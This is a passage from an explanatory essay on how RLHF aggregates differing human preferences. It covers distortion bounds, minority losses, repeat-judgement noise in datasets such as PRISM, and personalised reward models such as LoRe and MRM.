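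Another possibility is to time the labelers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological model in which a person chooses once the evidence they have accumulated reaches a threshold. The more someone prefers one option, the faster they tend to reach the threshold. If we ignore the timing, this model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With the timing, Echenique and colleagues can weight each vote so that the weighted votes average to the population's mean preference, even if each anonymous labeler votes only once.

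Their method worked on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. They haven't shown that it works for comparisons of chatbot responses, and standard preference datasets don't record response times. The main version also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious labeler who takes longer over every decision could look like someone who hardly cares. Long responses also take time to read, whatever the reader thinks of them.

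### How bad can the average get?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a training method's *distortion* to measure how far it can fall short of the best average utility. Distortion is the highest average utility that any single model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility that the best model would give them.

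They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

This $\beta$ measures how reliably people vote for the response they value more, and is unrelated to the penalty for drift. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, that falls to 62%.

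Now suppose that a fifth of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group almost always votes for the special response. The second group votes against it only 62% of the time, because their preference is weak. The votes cancel out, and every pair of responses ties at 50%. The special response has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the votes don't distinguish it. With many responses to choose from, a method that guesses will almost always miss it and achieve about 40% of the highest possible average utility.

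Gölz and colleagues used populations like this to prove that, when each user votes once, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta=5$ and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches 1, meaning no loss at all. It may seem odd that noisier voters are easier to serve. When votes are noisy, the chance of voting for a response rises almost in proportion to how much better it is, so the vote shares contain information about strength of preference. People who vote reliably even over trifles destroy that information.

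One method reaches this limit exactly. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed, does without a score for each response. It trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one of them. It then looks for a language model that no rival would beat in more than half of comparisons:

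$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Game theorists call such a solution a Nash equilibrium, and it can be a mixture of responses. Suppose a third of people prefer Q to P, another third prefer P to R, the remaining third prefer R to Q, and everyone is otherwise indifferent and chooses at random. Each response then beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Nash learning gives all three equally often. If slightly fewer people prefer Q to P, RLHF without a penalty for drift gives P every time, whereas the Nash mixture hardly changes.

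The mixture offers variety, but each person still gets a response at random. In the summary example, Nash learning would always choose the medium length rather than a mixture, because medium beats both of the others. Nash learning guarantees a limit on the worst loss, but it doesn't guarantee the best average.

For large $\beta$, the bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved compare as follows:

| Method | No penalty for drift | Limited drift from the starting model |
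|---|---|---|
| Any method, one vote per user | at least about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model writes. Suppose most users love response Z and like X a little, while a tiny minority likes only Y. Nearly all the comparisons in the data pit X or Y against Z. Because the minority prefers Y to Z, Y wins slightly more often than X does, so the reward model scores Y above X, although X has a far higher average utility. This error matters because the starting model almost never writes Z and the limit on drift stops it from learning to, so training pushes it towards Y.

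Later work makes this look much less alarming for RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to the difference between the responses people compared and those the starting model tends to write. If the two match, and the developer caps extreme reward scores, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. A mismatch increases the loss, but only moderately unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down simply because users differ.

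A developer who has people compare the starting model's own responses, roughly as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, should be near the favourable case, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' responses may not be. Even in the favourable case, these limits are for the worst population anyone could construct, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

The same mathematics applies to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for one of two anonymous models' answers, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site's top-ranked model could therefore be considerably less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

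### What a minority loses

Distortion concerns only the average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, compare a model trained on everyone's votes with one trained only for group $u$, and measure how much worse the shared model does by that group's own reward. They prove that this gap is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data and $\epsilon$ is the group's distinctiveness, defined as the distance between its preferences and those of a reference group, minus the largest distance between any other group's preferences and those of the same reference group. Because $\epsilon$ must be positive, the bound applies only to the group whose preferences are farthest from the reference group's. The penalty for drift is again $\beta$, and $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the models.

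The bound grows in proportion to a group's distinctiveness but depends only weakly on its size. The factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.5 for a group that makes up half the data, 0.8 for a fifth and 0.99 for a hundredth. So as a group shrinks from half of all users to almost none, the guaranteed loss at most doubles.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is a strong name for it. The theorem puts a minimum on the loss from giving different groups the same model, much as the variance did in the squared-loss calculation. The loss is measured against a model made for one group alone. No single model can match that for every group if the groups want different things, and this includes the model they propose as a remedy. The theorem doesn't establish that standard training misses the best average, or that the loss is large, since the constants could make the bound tiny.

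In their experiments, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews using simulated votes. In 80% of the data the voters preferred positive reviews, and in the other 20% they preferred short ones. Standard training on the pooled votes produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A review can be both positive and short, so shorter reviews could have satisfied the minority with little loss to the majority.

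In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group outnumbered the other two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, no better than guessing. At ten to one, it fell to 42%.

The proposed remedy sorts users into groups by their votes, fits a reward model to each group, and trains one language model to maximise the score of whichever group is worst off. On one of the datasets, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time when judging for one group and 60% for the other. Standard training scored 56% and 52% when the groups were equal in size, and 55% and 45% when the ratio was ten to one. The equal-group comparison is fairer because the original data for the remedy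 were also evenly split. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Comparisons also cannot show, even in principle, which group is worst off, because they reveal the differences between a group's scores but not their level. Adding ten points to every score in one group leaves its predicted votes unchanged, but can change which group looks worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores avoids this ambiguity. To help the worst-off group, a developer has to decide separately when two groups count as equally well served.

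### Guarantees for each group

All of these methods produce one model that treats every user the same way. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the response depend on which groups a user belongs to. An assistant might know a user's groups from account settings or stored memories. The groups can overlap, so someone could be both a beginner and a parent. Training still needs only one vote per person.

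Their algorithm keeps a separate mixture of responses for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixtures for that user's groups. Given enough votes, it guarantees every group the same distortion bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The number of votes required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks.

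The guarantee gets much better when members of a group agree. If they share a favourite response, and the limit on drift allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If people's preferences are unrelated to their group, the earlier bound of about $\beta/2$ still applies, and no algorithm can improve on it.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. The algorithm received one simulated vote per person, and the researchers measured how well it served each group using ratings from people outside the training data. Its distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treated everyone alike, and 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. Nash learning did better than random for the population as a whole, but it made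 several groups worse off.

They also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different personas. The worst-group figures were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning. This test is closer to what an assistant does, but the ratings came from a model following descriptions of people, and they may be more predictable than ratings from real people. In both tests, the researchers set aside some of the ratings to help choose the groups. A developer with less informative groups can expect a smaller gain.

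A guarantee for a group of users still averages over the group's members. It compares what they receive with the best single mixture for all of them, so a guarantee for beginners may not help a beginner who wants unusually technical answers.

### What a better rule can repair

In the summary example, switching from medium summaries to short ones raises the average reward from 1 to 4/3. Linked votes or response times could in principle help a developer discover this. But the switch lowers the reward for types A and C from 1 to 0, so a developer who cared most about the worst-off users would keep the medium length. Whether the medium summary is a mistake therefore depends on whether the average is the right goal, which a developer can't determine by estimating the average more accurately.

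If each type of user gets its favourite length instead, the rewards are 4, 4 and 1, for an average of 3, which is two points higher than with medium summaries. A better aggregation rule gains a third of a point, but no model that gives everyone the same summary can gain the other five thirds. The numbers are invented, so the proportions could be very different for real users.

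## How far do real users differ from the average?

Counting how often people disagree is not enough to replace invented numbers with real ones, because some disagreements would disappear or reverse if the same people judged the same responses again. Adapting to those disagreements would help nobody.

### Separating taste from noise

Take the earlier case in which 60% of choices favour response A over response B. If everyone is torn and picks A six times in ten, two different people agree 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and one person who makes the choice twice also agrees with herself 52% of the time. If 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, two people still agree 52% of the time, but everyone agrees with themselves every time. More generally, if $p_u$ is the probability that user $u$ picks A,

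$$P(\text{one person repeats a choice}) - P(\text{two people agree}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_u)$$

The gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other measures stable differences between them. To calculate it, researchers need people to judge the same pair of responses twice, ideally far enough apart that they forget their first answer. Few datasets include these repeat judgements.

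The existing evidence suggests that people's comparisons contain a lot of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. The choices they had originally marked as only "slightly better" were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

More repeat judgements come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people held conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a hidden 100-point scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They found 683 pairs of ratings, and 20% differed by at least 15 points. For the typical annotator, though, 56% of their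 own pairs differed by that much. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

People have little at stake in a greeting, and Ghafouri and colleagues attribute more than half of the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text to people having no real preference. But people also rate harm inconsistently. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, the same person's ratings of equivalent prompts in different words differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it.

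People's general statements about what they want seem steadier than their specific judgements. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them their own descriptions of how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself, and 47% edited it when given the chance. Participants also rated and ranked four conversations in the same session, and the conversation they rated highest came first in their ranking only 69% of the time. This isn't a retest, but a system predicting someone's favourite can't be expected to do much better than that.

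A second way to separate taste from noise is to fit a model to some of a person's choices and check whether it predicts their other choices better than a pooled model does. A model fitted to somebody else serves as a control. If it predicts the person's choices equally well, the personal model has learned only what people have in common. This test doesn't need repeat judgements, but it detects only differences that carry over across prompts, and only if the model can learn them from the available data.

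### What people disagree about

Before talking to any model, the PRISM participants rated how important various attributes of a model were. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should share their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The variance is about three times as large for values as for the more objective attributes.

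Their choices among models varied too. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the most popular model for the US sample, when shown beside three others, would be someone's first choice only 45% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, so this model was a clear favourite, but more than half of first choices would still be for other models. Noise explains some of this variation. The study's design explains some too, because participants wrote their own prompts, and those who preferred different models may have asked different questions. However, a few participants asked the same question, including seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists, and preferences still differed among people with matching prompts.

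Later datasets collect more from each person or give several people the same prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Community Alignment, whose median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) has the cleanest design because all its participants judged the same pairs, but the pairs were pictures of app screens rather than written answers. Datasets like these remain scarce, and *EpiPersona* (2026) describes preference data that identifies individuals as exceedingly difficult to collect.

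| Dataset | People | Countries | Judgements | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 75 | 68,371 ratings | answers to their own prompts |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 5 | 233,319 comparisons | answers to their own prompts and to set prompts, 2,582 of them shared by at least ten people |
| PRISM-X (2026) | 530 | 52 | about 67,800 judgements | four models' answers to their own prompts |
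| Generated app screens (2026) | 20 | not stated | 12,000 comparisons | the same 600 pairs |

In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India 20 everyday prompts each, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, people picked one of four responses. The researchers had curated three of the four from model outputs so that two reflected opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and one was balanced. They averaged each person's choices to score that person from 0 to 1 on two such value dimensions.

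In every country, people's scores varied widely but formed a single peak near the balanced point. A compromise would therefore suit people much better here than in the earlier example, where they split between iced and hot coffee. However, some of the spread would have appeared even if everyone had identical tastes, because only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions. The peak is also hard to interpret, since someone with a middling score may have picked balanced answers throughout or switched between the extremes.

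Current models weren't at the peak. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the same prompts in English, and the models' scores clustered towards secular values and self-expression, covering only 41% of people's scores. Some users' distance from the generic response is therefore bias, like the $(y-m)^2$ term in the squared-loss calculation, and a developer could reduce it without knowing who is asking.

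The models' similarity also limits how much disagreement a dataset can record. People can't choose a religious answer to a question about grief if none of the options is religious. When four responses were sampled in the usual way, 60 to 80% of cases had none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security over self-expression. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, so it should show differences between people that PRISM would miss.

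### Does a person's own data improve predictions?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for those differences in both datasets. They gave each user a reward with two parts, one that everybody shares and one that belongs to that user alone:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent the response, $V$ holds a small set of directions in which responses can vary, $\bar{w}$ is how much people in general care about each direction, and $\delta_u$ is how user $u$ differs from $\bar{w}$. After training, the researchers set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measured how much accuracy on held-out choices changed.

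For 200 people from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each, adding a personal part to the shared model changed performance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shared part alone beat the existing reward model by about 3 points. The personal part showed no benefit even among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. In both datasets, a person's own model did about as well as one fitted to a randomly chosen other person.

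A method can also find no differences between users because it fails to detect them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with known preferences, and a user's own model beat another user's by 40 percentage points. They also split the people in the real PRISM data into two groups and planted opposite preferences in their responses, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for the method to detect a strong, simple difference.

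The planted difference was probably much cruder than most real tastes, and the researchers say that weaker preferences, or ones encoded differently, could still exist. The reward model that supplied $e(x,y)$ may also represent mainly what its training data rewarded and lose the details on which people differ. I think the result is evidence against large, easily learned differences in these datasets, but it doesn't show that people want the same thing.

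The same paper shows that a formatting error can inflate accuracy. The published code for LoRe, an earlier method for personalising reward models, stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as a bracketed list, so a model could use the brackets to tell them apart. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to 59%.

Other tests find small individual differences. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one person's judgements and had them predict that person's other judgements. With eight examples, they predicted helpfulness ratings correctly 52.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% when the examples came from other people. For harmlessness, the figures were 50.1% and 46.0%. The majority verdict of three annotators on the same item matched an individual's helpfulness rating 77% of the time. That figure is inflated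 because the individual was one of the three, and an assistant couldn't use this method because it doesn't have other people's votes on an answer it is about to give. Still, the result suggests that a rating depends in large part on the response itself.

Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small difference in their follow-up with real participants. They trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned a vector for each participant. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personalised model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, and the pooled one 4.3 points higher than the original model.

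Some stable differences between people don't affect which response to give. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted each PRISM participant a line that converts a shared reward into that person's ratings, with a slope for how much of the scale they use and an offset for how generous they are. This reduced the error in predicting ratings by 8.6%. The share of pairs in which the model identified the preferred response stayed at exactly 68.3%, because an upward-sloping line never changes which of two responses scores higher. A harsh rater and a generous one can want the same answer, so studies that compare raw ratings overstate how much a personalised response could help.

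### How much demographic groups reveal

If people of the same age, gender or country wanted similar responses, an assistant could adapt without any record of a person's past choices. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency predicted the participants' lines. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and generosity remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. If the two groups are equally large and have bell-shaped distributions, someone using gender to guess whether a random man or a random woman rates more generously would be right about 58% of the time. These results concern how people use a scale, so a trait might still predict which responses they prefer.

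Demographics predict people's questions somewhat better. In the original PRISM study, older people asked more often about elections and travel. Kirk and colleagues tested links between background and topic, and 11% passed a threshold that only 1% would pass by chance. But 84% of the clusters of similar prompts came from a mix of people at least as diverse as a random draw. Nationality also leaves a lot unexplained. Zhang and colleagues found people with every combination of the values they measured in each of the five countries.

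Group differences still matter to a developer. Kirk and colleagues simulated polling 100 American men to choose a single model for everyone. The chosen model tended to suit people who weren't men less well than one chosen by a representative sample. Small differences between group averages can affect which model wins a poll, even when they are a poor guide to any one member's preferences. Demographic data is therefore more useful for deciding whom to ask than for guessing what a particular person wants.

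### When personalisation has room to help

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) most directly compares disagreement between users with the gains from personalisation, using three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Reddit TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts judged by real annotators, and Dong and colleagues used the five who had contributed most. For PersonalLLM (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), they used eight existing reward models in place of users.

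| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The third column makes disagreement look more common than it is. If five people with identical tastes each slip one time in ten, at least one of them will dissent on 41% of pairs, close to the 49% for the real annotators. But two of the five would dissent on only 8% of pairs, so the 27% in the fourth column needs further explanation. The annotators may have differed in taste, or many pairs of summaries may have been about equally good. Dong and colleagues had no repeat judgements to help distinguish these explanations.

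The last column shows the limit on what personalisation can gain. If every user gets the same verdict, the majority verdict matches their choices most often on average. A perfect personalised model could improve on it by 13 to 19 percentage points for the Reddit annotators, or less if they sometimes contradict themselves. In P-SOUPS it could gain more than 40 points, because the dataset's designers built in the conflict between users and made each user perfectly consistent.

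Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, most of them built on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. The least personalised was an ordinary reward model trained on pooled judgements, and the most personalised was a separate reward model for each user. Some methods gave a shared model the user's identity, as a tag in the prompt or a learned vector, while others inferred preferences from a set of the user's past choices. One method placed three of the user's past comparisons in the prompt.

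The gains were largest on P-SOUPS, where there was the most room for improvement. The method that relied on examples in the prompt did little better than guessing on all three datasets, perhaps because such a small model learns poorly that way. On Reddit TL;DR, all the other methods performed about the same as the pooled model. The best method overall combined a shared model with a learned vector for each user and beat separate models by up to 6%. The paper's most prominent figure, up to 36%, is the difference between personalisation methods when users strongly disagree, not the gain over a pooled reward model. The data from real annotators contain almost no evidence of such a gain.

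One of the simulated users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model captured them, and the method with the best average score captured them only partly. A developer who compared only average scores would have missed this.

Personalisation also had side effects. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on general tests and trained it further on individual users' choices. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, its accuracy at recognising safer and better-reasoned responses fell by up to 20%. On Reddit TL;DR, where there was little to learn about individuals, it stayed roughly level. These tests measure how well a reward model judges responses, so they don't show that an assistant would become 20% less safe. They also compare each model with itself before the extra training, so training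 on such data might have caused some of the drop even without personalisation.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Two of those three datasets contain no real users, which is common because real ones are expensive. Zollo and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and had ten existing reward models score them. A simulated user is a weighted mixture of the ten:

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

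Drawing new weights produces a new user, so researchers can create thousands. Among 1,000 of these users, a majority preferred the same response for only about half of the prompts. Zollo and colleagues also gave a reward model descriptions of 1,000 different people and told it to judge as each would. This time, a majority agreed on close to 90% of the prompts, so asking a model to imitate people seems to produce too little variety.

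More variety isn't necessarily more realistic. A setting in the random draw controls how much the simulated users differ, so their level of disagreement is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding. Zollo and colleagues compared their users with American opinion surveys, and the spread of answers was closer to the public's than that of any language model in an earlier study. But a simulated population can match the overall spread of opinion even if no individual in it has a combination of tastes that a real person would have. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users behave much like humans.

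Simulation is better suited to testing methods, because researchers know exactly what each simulated user wants and can check whether a method recovers it, as Eldagla and colleagues did with their planted preferences. A method that fails with perfectly consistent users is unlikely to succeed with people who give the same greeting a 10 and a 100. Success with simulated users is weaker evidence, because they never change their minds and the differences between them may be unusually easy to learn.

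PRISM-X tested another kind of simulation against the people it was meant to imitate. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each participant's demographics and self-descriptions and had it rank that participant's conversations. Its average scores for the four systems correlated almost perfectly with the human ones. But it identified the individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participants' own ratings. Simulated users like these can help show which system is more popular overall, but they are a poor substitute for asking a particular person whether a response suits them.

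### Do users far from the average lose more?

None of these studies plots real users' loss from a shared response against the distance between their preferences and the population average. So the claim that someone twice as far from the average loses four times as much still rests on the assumption that loss grows with the square of the distance.

The closest evidence is a chart by Dong and colleagues showing how well each method predicted the choices of eight simulated users, including one who usually opposed the majority. The pooled model predicted this user poorly, but that is almost true by definition, since a model that has learned the majority's choices will mispredict anyone who regularly makes the opposite ones. The chart doesn't establish how quickly predictions worsen as users differ more from the average, or how much the user would mind.

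A test with real people would also have to avoid mistaking noise for distance from the average. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the majority on half of all pairs, so they appear further from the average than any of the five Reddit annotators. A pooled model would predict this person's choices badly, but so would any other model, and no personalised response would help. To guard against this, researchers could estimate each person's distance from one set of judgements, measure the loss on another, and repeat some items to see who is consistent. They would also need people to rate how much worse one response is than another. Community Alignment has enough people per prompt for a first attempt at measuring distance, but it records only which responses they chose.

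## How can a model learn one user's preferences from little data?

After a week with an assistant, a user may have revealed their preferences only a few times, and some of those choices will have been careless. The system will adapt to noise if it treats every choice as fully reliable, but it can't ignore the choices without falling back on the response meant for the average user.

### How far to trust the user's own data

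In the Ana and Ben example, users' general tendencies had a variance of 4, so ignoring them added 4 to the average squared loss. Suppose ideal levels across a whole population have the same variance, $\tau^2 = 4$. The system can't measure anyone's ideal level directly. Each observation, such as a request for more detail, equals the ideal plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2 = 16$, so a typical error is twice as large as a typical user's distance from the population average.

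Using the population mean for every user gives an expected squared error of 4, however much data arrives. Using only the average of a user's own $n$ observations gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, which is 16 after one observation, 4 after four and 1 after sixteen. With fewer than four observations, the population mean is therefore more accurate on average than the user's data alone.

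It can do better still by combining the two. *Partial pooling* estimates one user's preferences from that user's data together with what the system knows about other users. If $m$ is the population mean and $\bar{x}$ is the user's own average, the estimate is

$$m + w(\bar{x} - m)$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $a_u$ be the user's true deviation from the mean and $e$ the error in $\bar{x}$. The estimate misses by $w(a_u + e) - a_u$, or $we - (1-w)a_u$. Since the error is unrelated to the deviation, the average squared miss is

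$$(1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The part with $\tau^2$ is the loss from ignoring real differences between people, and the part with $\sigma^2$ is the loss from believing noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

| Observations | Population mean | User's own average | Weight $w$ | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
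| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At a *cold start*, when the system has no earlier interactions with the user, the weight is zero and the user gets the population mean.

The formula needs both variances, and a system that underestimates the noise can do worse than one that doesn't personalise at all. If it took $\sigma^2$ to be 4, it would give a single observation a weight of 0.5, and its loss would be 5. Developers who have repeat judgements from other users can estimate both variances from them.

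Partial pooling also helps some users at the expense of others. After four observations, it moves each user's estimate halfway back to the mean. For someone whose ideal lies 6 points from the mean, the average squared error is then 10, compared with 4 if the model used only their own average. If ideals follow a bell curve, about 8% of users are far enough from the mean to do better without pooling.

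If the sixteen observations come from four tasks, with four from each, a system that learns a separate profile for each task from that task alone has a loss of 2 instead of 0.8. Separate profiles can therefore do worse than a single profile even when preferences do change with the task. For example, if the variance of 4 consists of 3 for the user's general tendency and 1 for the user-task interaction, a single profile built from all sixteen observations misses the interaction but has a loss of only about 1.5. Separate profiles become better only when the interaction makes up more than about 42% of the variance. Partial pooling can also combine the two approaches here by pulling each task's estimate towards the user's overall average, which lowers the loss in this example to about 1.4.

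### Shared features and personal weights

A single number can describe a response's level of detail, but a language model's internal representation of the response can contain thousands of numbers, and twenty comparisons aren't enough to learn a separate weight for each. Several methods from 2024 therefore learn most of the model from everyone's data and learn only a short vector for each person.

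P-RLHF, the method in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, comes closest to the formula above. It gives user $i$ the vector $e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ represents what users have in common and $o_i$ is that user's offset. The language model receives this vector with the prompt, much as if it were a few extra words, and can also take a written description of the user as input. Training adjusts the vectors and the language model together. An unknown user gets $e_0$ alone, which is equivalent to the population mean.

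For a new user, PAL, the ideal-point method of Chen and colleagues, needs to learn only that user's weights on its shared prototypes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes variational preference learning (VPL), which uses a shared encoder network trained on other users' comparisons. The encoder converts the new user's past comparisons into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input, so nothing has to be fitted to that user.

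Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, simplified this approach by borrowing from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each film and a rating in every cell. Most cells are empty, but if a few underlying tastes explain the ratings, each row is a weighted sum of a few shared rows. A system can then estimate a person's weights from the films they have rated and fill in the rest. The same table for language models would need a column for every possible prompt and response, so Bose and colleagues replaced the shared rows with functions that score any text:

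$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i,1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{i,B}R_B(x,y)$$

LoRe's training fits the $B$ base rewards and all the users' weights together. One base reward might favour short, plain answers and another long, technical ones, with each person somewhere in between. For a new user, LoRe freezes the base rewards and fits only the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to one. These restrictions leave less room to fit noise, but they also prevent LoRe from representing someone whose tastes lie outside every mixture of the base rewards, however much data that person supplies.

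Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used a similar sum and inferred a user's weights from 10 responses. In tests, people preferred the adapted answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. Some of that margin may come from changes that nearly everyone would like.

### Learning where to start

Limiting the number of weights doesn't tell a system what to assume about them before the data arrives. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, introduced, learns that starting point. It uses a weighted sum of base rewards, as LoRe does, but every user begins with the same weights $w_0$. Training repeats two steps:

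1. Take a user, start from $w_0$ and adjust the weights slightly to fit a tenth of that user's comparisons.
2. Test the adjusted weights on the user's other comparisons, then change $w_0$ and the base rewards so that the same small adjustment would have worked better.

The small adjustment is a kind of partial pooling. If a system estimating someone's preferred level of detail starts at the mean $m$ and takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on half the squared error, its new estimate is $m + \alpha(\bar{x} - m)$, where $\alpha$ has the same role as $w$. MRM also gives more weight in training to users whose adjusted models perform worst, so that users whose preferences are easy to learn don't dominate training.

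Cai and colleagues compared the methods on people who were not in the training data and who supplied a few comparisons afterwards. PRISM participants had about six conversations each, half of which were held out for testing. Reddit annotators each compared 50 pairs of summaries. The figures are the percentage of held-out choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
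|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| MRM with a newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 |

On PRISM, the pooled model beat all three earlier methods. MRM improved on the pooled model by 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. The larger gains in the bottom row come partly from better underlying features, which the other methods lacked. When Cai and colleagues removed the learned starting point and trained each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model. So a personal model with a poor starting point can lose more accuracy to noise than it gains from fitting the user's preferences.

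MRM was only 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM users whose preferences it predicted least well, which is worse than guessing. Some of this is due to chance, because selecting the lowest results also selects those that were low by bad luck. If every user had 20 test pairs and the model's true accuracy were 65% for all of them, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would still average about 46%.

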